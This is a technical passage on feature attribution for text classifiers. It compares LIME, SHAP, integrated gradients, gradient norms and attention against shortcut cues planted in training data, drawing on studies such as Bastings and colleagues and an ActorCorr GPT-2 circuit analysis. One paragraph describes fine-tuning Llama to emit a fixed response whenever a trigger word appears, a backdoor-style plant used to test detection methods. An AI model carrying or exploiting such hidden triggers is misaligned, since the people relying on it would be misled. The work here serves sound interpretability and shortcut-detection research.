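Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. In one explanation, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

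SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows Shapley values from game theory. Imagine adding the words to an empty input one at a time. Each word changes the output by an amount that depends on which words are already there, and its Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

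The sum covers every set S of the other words, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the outputs for the full input and the empty one. A sentence of 20 words has about a million possible sets, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the values with Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's linear fit with different weights. LIME gives more weight to masks close to the original text, while Kernel SHAP gives more weight to those that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they found that the weighting noticeably changes how the method divides the effect of interacting features.

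Some researchers use attention weights as scores instead. These are numbers that a network such as BERT computes anyway, and they control how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens. But information also reaches the output by other routes, so Sundararajan and colleagues warn that attention alone gives an incomplete picture. BERT also has many sets of attention weights, one for each "head" in each layer, with no obvious way to combine them. (Head-based Token Attribution, which comes up later with generative classifiers, also starts from attention heads.)

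### Two redundant cues

A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose a classifier has learned two cues for contradiction, and either one is enough. Let a be 1 if the first cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b be the same for the second cue. The logit is

f(a, b) = 6 · min(1, a + b)

Both cues are present, so the logit is 6. Without them it would be 0.

At this input, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change to either cue doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. Deleting one cue doesn't change the output either, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 6, the same as f(1, 1).

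Integrated gradients with a zero baseline follows the path a = b = α, along which the logit is 6 · min(1, 2α). The logit's slope with respect to each cue is 6 until α reaches one half, then 0. The average slope is 3, so each cue scores 3, and the two scores add up to 6.

The four possible masks give outputs of 0, 6, 6 and 6. If a linear model has a constant term and counts all four equally, its weight for a is the average output with a minus the average output without it, which is 6 − 3 = 3. The weight for b is also 3. The Shapley values are also 3, since each cue adds 6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second.

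LIME itself might not give 3. Ribeiro and colleagues' linear model has no constant term, and without one the equally weighted fit gives each cue a score of 4. Proximity weights also change the scores. If we keep the constant term but give the full text a weight of 1, the copies missing one cue 0.5 each and the copy missing both 0.1, each cue's score falls from 3 to 1.2. This is because the three masks nearest the original all have an output of 6, so the fit becomes flatter as they receive more of the weight.

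Someone who had only the gradients would miss this shortcut, since scores of 0 suggest that the classifier uses neither word. The zero effect of deleting one cue is still useful, because it shows that removing that word alone won't change the prediction. Scores of 3 reveal both cues, but they might wrongly suggest that deleting one would halve the logit.

Very different rules can give scores of 3. The first rule in the table is the one above. Under the second, the cues' effects add up. Under the third, neither cue has an effect alone, much like the separate words of "3 out of 10".

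| Rule for the logit | Integrated gradients, each cue | Gradient, each cue | Fall in logit if one cue goes | Fall in logit if both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 · min(1, a + b) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3a + 3b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 · max(0, a + b − 1) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Shapley values and the equally weighted fit also give 3 in every row. To tell the rules apart, she would have to delete the cues separately and then together.

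Redundancy can also make the scores depend on the training run. If two cues nearly always occur together in the training data, two runs may produce equally accurate classifiers that rely mostly on different cues. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are this closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that stays the same across the two runs must either tie the cues or be wrong about at least one of the classifiers.

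### Settings that change the scores

Two "gradient" scores may be computed differently, because there are several ways to combine a token's slopes into one number. Suppose a token's embedding has four numbers and its slopes are 3, −3, 0 and 0. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, is 6. The L2 norm is about 4.2. The plain mean is 0 because the positive and negative slopes cancel, even though the logit is sensitive to this token. Gradient times input takes the dot product of the slopes and the embedding, which is 6 if the embedding is (1, −1, 0, 0) and 0 if it is (1, 1, 0, 0). Researchers have used all four methods, and the next section covers which ones find planted cues.

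Another choice is whether to explain the logit f or the probability p. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and its slope is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit. This factor is the same for every token, so switching to probabilities doesn't change the ranking within one input for the plain gradient or gradient times input. It can change the ranking for integrated gradients, because p varies along the path. The choice also affects comparisons between inputs. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same logit gradient yields much smaller scores when the prediction is confident.

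Scoring words by their effect on the probability can also make separate cues look redundant. Under the additive rule in the table, deleting one cue lowers the logit from 6 to 3 but the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953. Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME for probabilities, while many gradient studies use logits.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how integrated gradients change with the choice of output score, using a language model that answered 120 questions. Nguyen made three rankings of the prompt's tokens, by their contribution to the logit, the probability and the log-probability of each generated token. The rank correlations between the three rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

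The choice of baseline matters because integrated gradients divides the difference in logit between the input and the baseline among the words. For text, researchers use a zero vector, an average embedding, or a special token such as the one for a hidden or unknown word. In the example of the redundant cues, a baseline that already contained b would have the same logit as the input, and both cues would score 0. A mask token could cause the same problem if the classifier treated it as evidence for a class. LIME requires a similar choice between deleting words and replacing them with a special token. The classifier may behave oddly on these unfamiliar inputs, as it may when premises are deleted.

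For integrated gradients, the number of steps is the easiest setting to check, because the user can see when the scores fall short of 6. With five steps, the redundant cues get 2.4 each, a total of 4.8. With 25 steps, the total is 5.76. LIME has no such check on its total. Its scores depend on which masks it draws, and the number of possible masks doubles with each extra word, so longer texts need more samples. Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 samples.

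### From single inputs to a list of suspect words

A developer who wants to know what a classifier relies on in general can score a whole corpus and combine the scores for each word. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, describe the usual steps. Language models split some words into fragments, so they first add up the scores of each word's fragments. They then add up the absolute scores of all the word's occurrences and multiply by a factor C(w):

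g(w) = C(w) · Σ |score of w at each occurrence|

The result is a sum if C(w) is 1 and an average if C(w) is one divided by the number of occurrences. Absolute values combine evidence for a class with evidence against it, so keeping the signs and making a separate list for each class is better for finding shortcuts.

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) explains why neither the sum nor the average of a word's scores gives a good list. Scores are noisy, and a word such as "the" occurs so often that its small errors add up to a large sum. With the average, a word that occurred once and happened to get a high score goes to the top. Ribeiro and colleagues take the square root of the sum, which narrows the gaps between words but doesn't change their order.

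Mor and colleagues propose a correction for Anchor, a method that marks a word as important if the classifier nearly always keeps its prediction when the other words change at random. For a given class, let A⁺(w) be the number of occurrences of word w that Anchor marks and A⁻(w) the number it doesn't mark. Let N⁺ and N⁻ be the totals for all words. The corrected score is

q(w) = (1/α) · A⁺(w)/N⁺ − (1/α − 1) · A⁻(w)/N⁻

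The user chooses α, the assumed probability that a marked word is genuine. The first term is high for words that make up a large share of the marked tokens. The second term subtracts an allowance for noise, which is largest for common words that Anchor rarely marks.

The following made-up numbers show the effect, with α = 0.5, 10,000 marked tokens and a million unmarked ones:

| Word | Occurrences | Marked | Share marked | Corrected score |
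|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.051 |
| "nobody" | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.080 |
| A misspelling | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

"The" has the most marks and the misspelling has the highest share, but "nobody" has the highest corrected score. A simpler remedy is to add a constant to the counts, as Gururangan and colleagues did for PMI.

On Amazon reviews of toys and games, "Christmas" was one of the words that most often led a BERT classifier to predict spam. A developer would want to investigate this, since honest customers also buy toys for Christmas. Producing a list of such words can be slow. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to process 10,000 documents with the published version of Anchor. With better code it still took more than an hour, and their approximations made the computation up to 30 times faster with little loss of quality.

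### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in PNAS) proves a limit on what integrated gradients and SHAP can reveal. It considers a user who has only the scores for one input and wants to know how the model would behave if a feature changed somewhat, such as whether the output depends on that feature at all near its present value.

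The theorem applies to any method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this last condition.

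Under these conditions, any rule for deciding between two behaviors from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When a user tests whether the output depends on a feature, sensitivity is the probability of detecting a real dependence, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. Both are worst-case values over all models in the class. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

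The proof relies on the freedom to change a model far from the input. With a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to f(x) − f(b), regardless of the model's values between b and x. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, one model could rise steadily from 0 to 3 while another reaches 3 halfway and stays flat. The feature gets a score of 3 in both models, but only the first responds to it near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behavior and any score, the class contains a model that has both. This argument doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which they prove can reliably answer the question for small enough changes. For larger changes, it can fail too.

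A worst case may be rare, so they also looked at average performance. For one family of simple curves, they proved that a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the true slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. When they used the scores to identify features that the output was sensitive to, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

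The theorem doesn't apply directly to deleting words. A word is either present or absent, while the proof requires a feature with more than a few possible values. Deleting a word may also mean replacing it with the baseline, a change the theorem doesn't cover. But the table of three rules shows a similar ambiguity for words, since removing a cue with a score of 3 can lower the classifier's output by 0, 3 or 6.

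A method that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions isn't necessarily more reliable, but it can still be useful. Nguyen found that integrated gradients is not complete on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Even with 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 47 percent of that change. Yet when he removed tokens in order of their scores, the ranking still did better than random orders for 91 percent of the generated tokens he tested. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

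Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. This can take many runs. In their example with ten continuous features, detecting a small effect with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms takes about 20,000. Testing two particular words takes only four versions of each text, but the developer has to suspect those words already.

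Tests with a known answer are still informative because the theorem concerns guarantees for every model in a very broad class, including models built to mislead the method. Training on real text produces a much narrower range of models. If researchers plant a cue, confirm that the classifier relies on it and check where the scores rank it, they can measure how often a method succeeds on classifiers of that kind. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on simple classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so the right answer was known. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words on average. Given the theorem, such a result may not hold for a different architecture or a more complicated cue.

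## Do these scores put a planted token at the top of the ranking?

Real training data doesn't come with a list of the words a classifier relies on, so a developer has nothing to compare attribution scores against. Bastings and colleagues therefore added invented tokens to the training data, confirmed that classifiers had learned to use them, and checked where four attribution methods ranked them. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient put the planted tokens at the top almost every time, and more elaborate methods did worse. On an older kind of network, the methods ranked in a different order.

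### Planting a cue

The experiment used three kinds of cue. The first is a single token, where #0 anywhere in a text means label 0 and #1 means label 1. The second is a token in context, where the same rule holds only if the text also contains another invented token. The third is an ordered pair, where the text contains both #0 and #1 and whichever comes first gives the label. The two-token cues are meant to resemble ratings such as "3 out of 10".

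In the Google post, Filippova and Ebert illustrate the ordered pair with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 (negative) because "zeroa" comes first. If "onea" is missing, the sentence keeps its original positive label.

Bastings and colleagues planted each cue in three English datasets, each with two labels. SST-2 has sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens. IMDB has whole reviews, about ten times longer. Toxicity has Wikipedia comments of varied length, 9 percent of them toxic.

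To make a synthetic example, they took an existing text, inserted the cue at random positions and changed the label to whatever the cue required. They added enough of these to make each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the labels, so that a classifier would learn to ignore either token when it appeared without the other.

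### Does the classifier really use it?

They trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, on each of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. Two checks showed that the classifiers used the cues:

- On new texts that all contained the cue, accuracy was at least 99.7 percent in every case.
- Classifiers trained on the original data got 50 percent on the same texts, so nothing else in them predicted the label.

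The classifiers still worked on the original test sets, where their accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three cues.

These checks are convincing for the single token and the ordered pair, but they are incomplete for the token in context. Every text in the synthetic test set contained the extra token, so a classifier that relied only on #0 or #1 would also have scored 100 percent. The training data favored the full rule, but the reported accuracies don't show that the classifiers learned it. If a classifier didn't, an attribution method would lose points for correctly giving the extra token a low score.

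### Precision@k and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues used two measures. Let k be the number of tokens in the cue, which is 1 for the single token and 2 for the others. Precision@k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that are planted ones, averaged over all texts in the synthetic test set D:

precision@k = (1/|D|) · Σₓ |top k tokens of x ∩ planted tokens of x| / k

Since k equals the number of planted tokens, this is also the share of the planted tokens that the method finds.

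Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to see all the planted tokens. The best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

Suppose that two methods score three reviews, each containing an ordered pair:

| | Places of the planted tokens, method A | Places of the planted tokens, method B |
|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Review 2 | 1 and 30 | 1 and 3 |
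| Review 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| **Precision@2** | (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 |
| **Mean rank** | (2 + 30 + 4) / 3 = 12 | (3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 3 |

The two methods have the same precision, but a reader using method B would see both tokens after reading three words per review. With method A, she would miss one of them in the second review unless she read 30 words.

### The results

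The table gives precision@k for the main methods. Each cell lists the results for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order, and the last column averages all nine results. For integrated gradients, the table uses the baseline with the best average on each network. LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced words with the unknown-word token.

| Network and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity | Average |
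|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | | |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.44 |
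| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.42 |
| **LSTM** | | | | |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.61 |
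| Gradient, mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Random order | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.05 |

On BERT, the L2 norm beat or tied every other method in eight of the nine tests and lost the ninth to LIME by only 0.01. On the LSTM, the L2 norm came fourth of the five methods on average, while gradient times input did almost twice as well as it did on BERT. A method recommended for one network therefore may not suit another.

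A method that finds a single planted token can still fail when the cue involves two. Gradient times input found the single token every time on the LSTM. When the cue was a token in context in an IMDB review, the method's precision fell to 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for a random order.

A method can rank part of a cue highly and still leave the reader many tokens to check. For the token in context on IMDB, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.77, which seems fairly good, but its mean rank was 97. A reader would have to go through about 97 tokens per review on average to see the whole cue. The mean rank was 110 for integrated gradients but only 2 for the L2 norm, so when the L2 norm missed one of the tokens, that token was usually close behind.

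### Why the settings matter so much

The L2 norm and the mean use the same gradients, but their average precision on BERT was 0.98 and 0.42, respectively. The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm. The mean seems to have given the planted token an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign. On SST-2, it ranked the single planted token first in 41 percent of the texts, yet the token's mean rank was 12. Its average rank in the remaining texts must therefore have been about 20, which is close to last in a text of 20 or so tokens. The mean also lets positive and negative slopes cancel, as in the small example above, but that would tend to leave a token in the middle of the ranking.

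A wrong sign is unsurprising because the mean slope describes the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which has little to do with whether the word counts for or against a class. Gradient times input shows the same pattern on BERT. A developer using either score would probably have found more of the planted tokens by also looking at the bottom of the ranking, though Bastings and colleagues didn't test this.

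Other settings mattered to varying degrees:

- **Logits or probabilities.** The choice made little difference to the gradient or to gradient times input. For integrated gradients on BERT with a mask-token baseline, switching to probabilities lowered the average precision from 0.65 to 0.43.
- **The baseline for integrated gradients.** With a zero baseline on BERT, precision was identical to that of gradient times input in all nine tests, so following the path from the baseline gained nothing. On the LSTM, the zero baseline had the best average.
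- **The number of steps.** Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely changed the results.
- **The number of LIME samples.** On BERT, LIME's precision for the single token in Toxicity rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000.
- **How LIME removes words.** Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than using the mask token, and on average deleting words outright was worse than replacing them.

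The reasons for these measured differences are mostly conjecture. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient works better on BERT because its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, might make the gradients less noisy. They also suggest that LIME does badly with the mask token because that token never appears during the classifier's fine-tuning, while the unknown-word token does. They ran no experiments to test either idea, such as training an LSTM with residual connections.

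Pezeshkpour and colleagues got much worse results in an early version of their paper, where they planted the words "dragon" and "lizard" in 30 percent of the SST training examples. Gradients ranked the planted word first only 12.1 percent of the time, and integrated gradients 13.5 percent. They had averaged the slopes of each token because an average, unlike the L2 norm, can be positive or negative. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice for the poor results.

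The averaging probably hurt, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Bastings and colleagues used the mean, it found the single token on SST-2 about 41 percent of the time, more than three times as often as in the earlier experiment. The two experiments also differed in the planted words, the share of examples that contained them and the details of training. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed without rerunning the earlier experiment with the L2 norm.

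### Does the gradient's success extend beyond BERT?

A test on newer models casts doubt on the idea that residual connections are enough. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used grammar in place of planted tokens. They had a model choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. In about 29,000 sentences of ordinary English, the results for three of their models were:

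| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Random order | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The gradient norm does far better than gradient times input on BERT, which agrees with the results for planted tokens. On Llama it is barely better than a random order, even though it has residual connections too. AttnLRP, which starts from the logit and divides it among the parts of the network layer by layer, does well on all three. Arras and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much between model families.

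Their evidence about what the model used is weaker than the evidence from the planting experiments. A sentence may contain other clues to the number of the verb, such as "these" or a second verb, and a method would get no credit for pointing to them. The norm might therefore do better on Llama if the model had a planted token to rely on. But the test gives no reason to assume that the best setting for BERT is also the best for newer models.

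Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, did plant a token in Llama. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A second version responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks. They measured how much of the total attribution fell on the trigger word:

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
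|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Deletion works perfectly on the second version because the trigger alone produces the response. It would do much worse with redundant cues like those in the previous section. Lee and colleagues think integrated gradients fails because the path from the baseline runs through points that don't correspond to any word.

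These figures are not comparable with precision@k, because a token in a long prompt can have the highest score and still receive only 4 percent of the total. Lee and colleagues also left out the gradient norm, the method that did best on BERT, so it remains untested here. The low scores for the first version are hard to interpret, since the methods may have failed or the model may have relied less on the trigger.

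*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for SHAP on BERT, using Yelp reviews with planted tokens that correlated with high ratings. Across 100 reviews, these tokens had large positive SHAP values for the highest rating and large negative ones for the lowest, compared with other tokens. SHAP therefore got the direction right on average, but an average doesn't show how often a planted token ranked first in a review.

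### Attention weights and the danger of a single run

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) made a cue out of very common words. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Because the labels were random, only the articles could predict them. The classifier was an LSTM with a single set of attention weights, so they didn't have to choose which weights to read.

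The classifier labeled over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. But the articles received just 8.6 percent of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. One possible reason is that an LSTM mixes information from neighboring words, so the classifier may have attended to a noun that already carried information about its article.

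Zhou and colleagues then added a control that is missing from the tests of gradients and LIME on invented tokens. They made the articles in one half of each review predict the label and chose those in the other half at random. A good method should highlight the predictive articles and ignore the random ones. When the predictive articles were in the second half, they got 12.0 percent of the attention on average over 11 training runs, and the random ones got about 12.6 percent.

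When the useful articles were in the first half, they received almost all the attention in the first run. But across all 11 runs, they received an average of only 15.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 25.7. If the first run was close to 100 percent, the other ten averaged about 8 percent. All the classifiers were over 97 percent accurate, so accuracy did not reveal the difference.

This matters because each result in the study by Bastings and colleagues comes from a single training run. Attention weights may vary more than gradients do. The L2 norm's good results on nine separately trained BERT classifiers are unlikely to be luck, but smaller differences are less reliable. For example, LIME's precision was 0.77 for one cue and 0.71 for another, and a second run could easily reverse that order.

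Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text from those alone. When all the articles in the reviews were useful, nearly all of these models selected them almost perfectly. When the reviews also contained useless articles, some models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, selected useless ones and missed useful ones. The design guarantees that the prediction depends on the selected words as a group, but some of those words may not affect it.

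### How much like a real shortcut is a planted token?

Real shortcuts differ from these planted tokens in several ways, most of which make the real ones harder to find. For example, the planted tokens were new to BERT's vocabulary, so everything it learned about them came from the planted examples during fine-tuning. Real shortcut words such as "nobody" and "not" already have meanings, and they also affect predictions in legitimate ways.

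New tokens may also have unusual embeddings, which could give them large gradients for reasons unrelated to the cue. Researchers could test this by planting a second new token that predicts nothing and checking where the L2 norm ranks it. Bastings and colleagues put cue tokens by themselves into some training texts, but they report no scores for those texts.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, argue that a planted cue should be natural. If researchers insert words such as "text" and "video" at random, the sentences become ungrammatical, and people may notice the cue without any attribution method. They planted their own cue without editing any sentences, by removing every negative example containing "movie" from the SST data so that the word appeared only in positive ones. A BERT classifier trained on the rest learned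 the cue, and its accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" fell to 47.5 percent. They show two sentences in which integrated gradients makes the cue easy to see, but they didn't measure how often it does so. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actor names, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives and first names in a user study.

Idahl and colleagues also define two numbers that help in comparing cues. Coverage is the share of all examples that contain the cue. Productivity is the share of those examples that have the cue's most common label. The table applies them to two of the planted cues and to the SNLI words from the section on word counts:

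| Cue | Coverage | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| #1 as a single planted token | about 8% | 100% |
| "movie" after removing the negative examples | under 3.3% | 100% |
| "sleeping" in SNLI | 1.3% | 84% |
| "Nobody" in SNLI | 0.4% | 93% |

The invented token #1 is about 19 times as common as "Nobody", and it predicts the label without exception, so a classifier can rely on it completely. A classifier has to weigh "sleeping" against the rest of the sentence, which makes it less clear that the cue should rank first. High precision for #1 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the precision for real artifacts than to an estimate of it.

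Low coverage also makes a cue easy to miss, which precision@k doesn't reflect because it only counts texts that contain the cue. A developer who looks at 20 random examples has about an even chance of seeing "movie" at least once, at 3.3 percent coverage, and about an 8 percent chance of seeing "Nobody", at 0.4 percent.

The measures also don't account for false alarms. Every text has a top-ranked token, even when the text contains no cue or the classifier has learned no shortcut. The L2 norm's precision of 0.99 means that it nearly always ranks a dominant cue first, but not that a top-ranked token is likely to be a shortcut.

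Filippova and Ebert suggest using the L2 norm to check BERT classifiers that read a single text, and repeating the experiment for cues based on syntax or word overlap. Their recommendation doesn't cover natural language inference, where the classifier reads two sentences.

For other classifiers, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run". Before analyzing the real classifier, the developer trains a similar one that has to use a known feature, then checks whether her attribution method highlights it. This takes extra training, but it lets her test different norms, baselines or numbers of samples before choosing one. The planted cue should resemble the one she is worried about. For example, if she suspects her classifier relies on ratings in long reviews, she should plant a phrase of several tokens in reviews of that length and repeat the training a few times.

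## Do the scores still work when the cue is rare and the classifier is a generative model?

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens planted cues about as rare as "Nobody" is in SNLI, which makes them much rarer than the invented token #1. Their classifier was GPT-2, a generative model that predicts the next token of a text and can classify by producing a label. An actor's name in about 72 training reviews was enough to create a strong shortcut, and attribution scores could be used to distinguish that name from other names. The researchers didn't test whether the name would rank first among all the words in a review.

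### How reliance grows with frequency

Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of IMDB film reviews cut to two sentences. Software located the actors' names, and the researchers replaced some of them with the name of a chosen actor of the same gender. They put one "Good" actor in positive reviews and one "Bad" actor in negative reviews. They picked four such pairs arbitrarily, including Morgan Freeman (Good) and Adam Sandler (Bad).

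Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and gave it each review in a prompt that offered two answers, A for negative and B for positive. They compared only the logits of "A" and "B" after the last token of the prompt.

To measure reliance, they swapped the names in about 10,000 test reviews. The anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC) is the accuracy lost when a review gets the name that points to the wrong label, averaged over the two classes. With each name in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, the mean accuracies of four classifiers were:

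| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Positive reviews lose 29.8 points with the Bad actor and negative reviews lose 36.5 with the Good actor, so the ACAC is about 33 points. (The paper also gives 72 reviews as 0.03 percent of the training set, but 72 of 24,862 is 0.3 percent.)

The four pairs differed a great deal. This table shows how many points of accuracy the classifiers lost on negative reviews when the Good actor replaced the original one:

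| Frequency | Training reviews per name (approx.) | Morgan Freeman | Meryl Streep | Tom Hanks | Cate Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.03% | 7 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.3% | 72 | 24 | 51 | 41 | 30 |
| 1% | 240 | 82 | 68 | 70 | 73 |

At a cue frequency of 1 percent, the classifiers got only 1 to 7 percent of these reviews right, so they relied almost completely on the name. Eshuijs and colleagues report a significant effect even at 0.1 percent, though in negative reviews it came from only two of the four names. A developer therefore can't tell from a cue's frequency alone whether her classifier has learned it.

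Two training reviews are unlikely to explain the 6-point loss for Cate Blanchett, so GPT-2 may have associated her name with praise before fine-tuning. ACAC can't distinguish such an association from one learned in fine-tuning, because it compares the planted name with whichever actor the review originally mentioned.

The researchers also varied the cue's purity, which Idahl and colleagues call productivity. At a frequency of 0.1 percent, the ACAC was still 4 points when only 80 percent of the reviews with the name had the expected label. This is small compared with the differences between names in the table, so it is weaker evidence than the 33 points at 0.3 percent.

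Reliance also depends on how much of the network can adapt to the cue. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) put Freeman and Sandler in 5 percent of the reviews, with a purity of 100 percent in one part of the training data and 85 percent in the other. They trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and froze the rest. The ACAC was 18.6 points, far less than for GPT-2, where the cue was a fifth as frequent. The experiments differ in other ways, but the frozen network is a plausible reason for the gap, because it averages the vectors of all the tokens and a name makes up only a small part of that average.

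### Which parts of GPT-2 carry the cue?

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. GPT-2 has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The researchers used a technique called path patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the classifier on a positive review that contains the Bad actor, and record the difference between the logits of "A" and "B".
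2. Replace the actor with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, run the classifier again, and store the output of every component.
3. Return to the first review, but swap one component's output for the stored one, and let the change reach only chosen later parts of the network.

If the logit difference changes a lot in the third run, that component carries information about the name. In 200 reviews, one head in the last layer had the largest direct effect on the answer, and two heads in the layer before it had smaller effects. No MLP layer had much direct effect. A second round of patching measured effects that pass through these heads, and these came mainly from the first MLP layer.

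The researchers concluded that MLP layers add information about the actor at the position of the name, and that the heads then copy label information from there to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2, a token's position receives information only from earlier tokens, so the name can push the answer toward a label regardless of the rest of the review.

To check this account, they ran the classifier on reviews with a random name and patched in only the identified route from the Bad actor. In positive reviews, the actor lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the patched route lowered it by 11.0. In negative reviews, the actor raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the patched route raised it by 11.4. The route accounts for 56 percent of the effect in positive reviews and 69 percent in negative reviews, so the rest must reach the answer in other ways.

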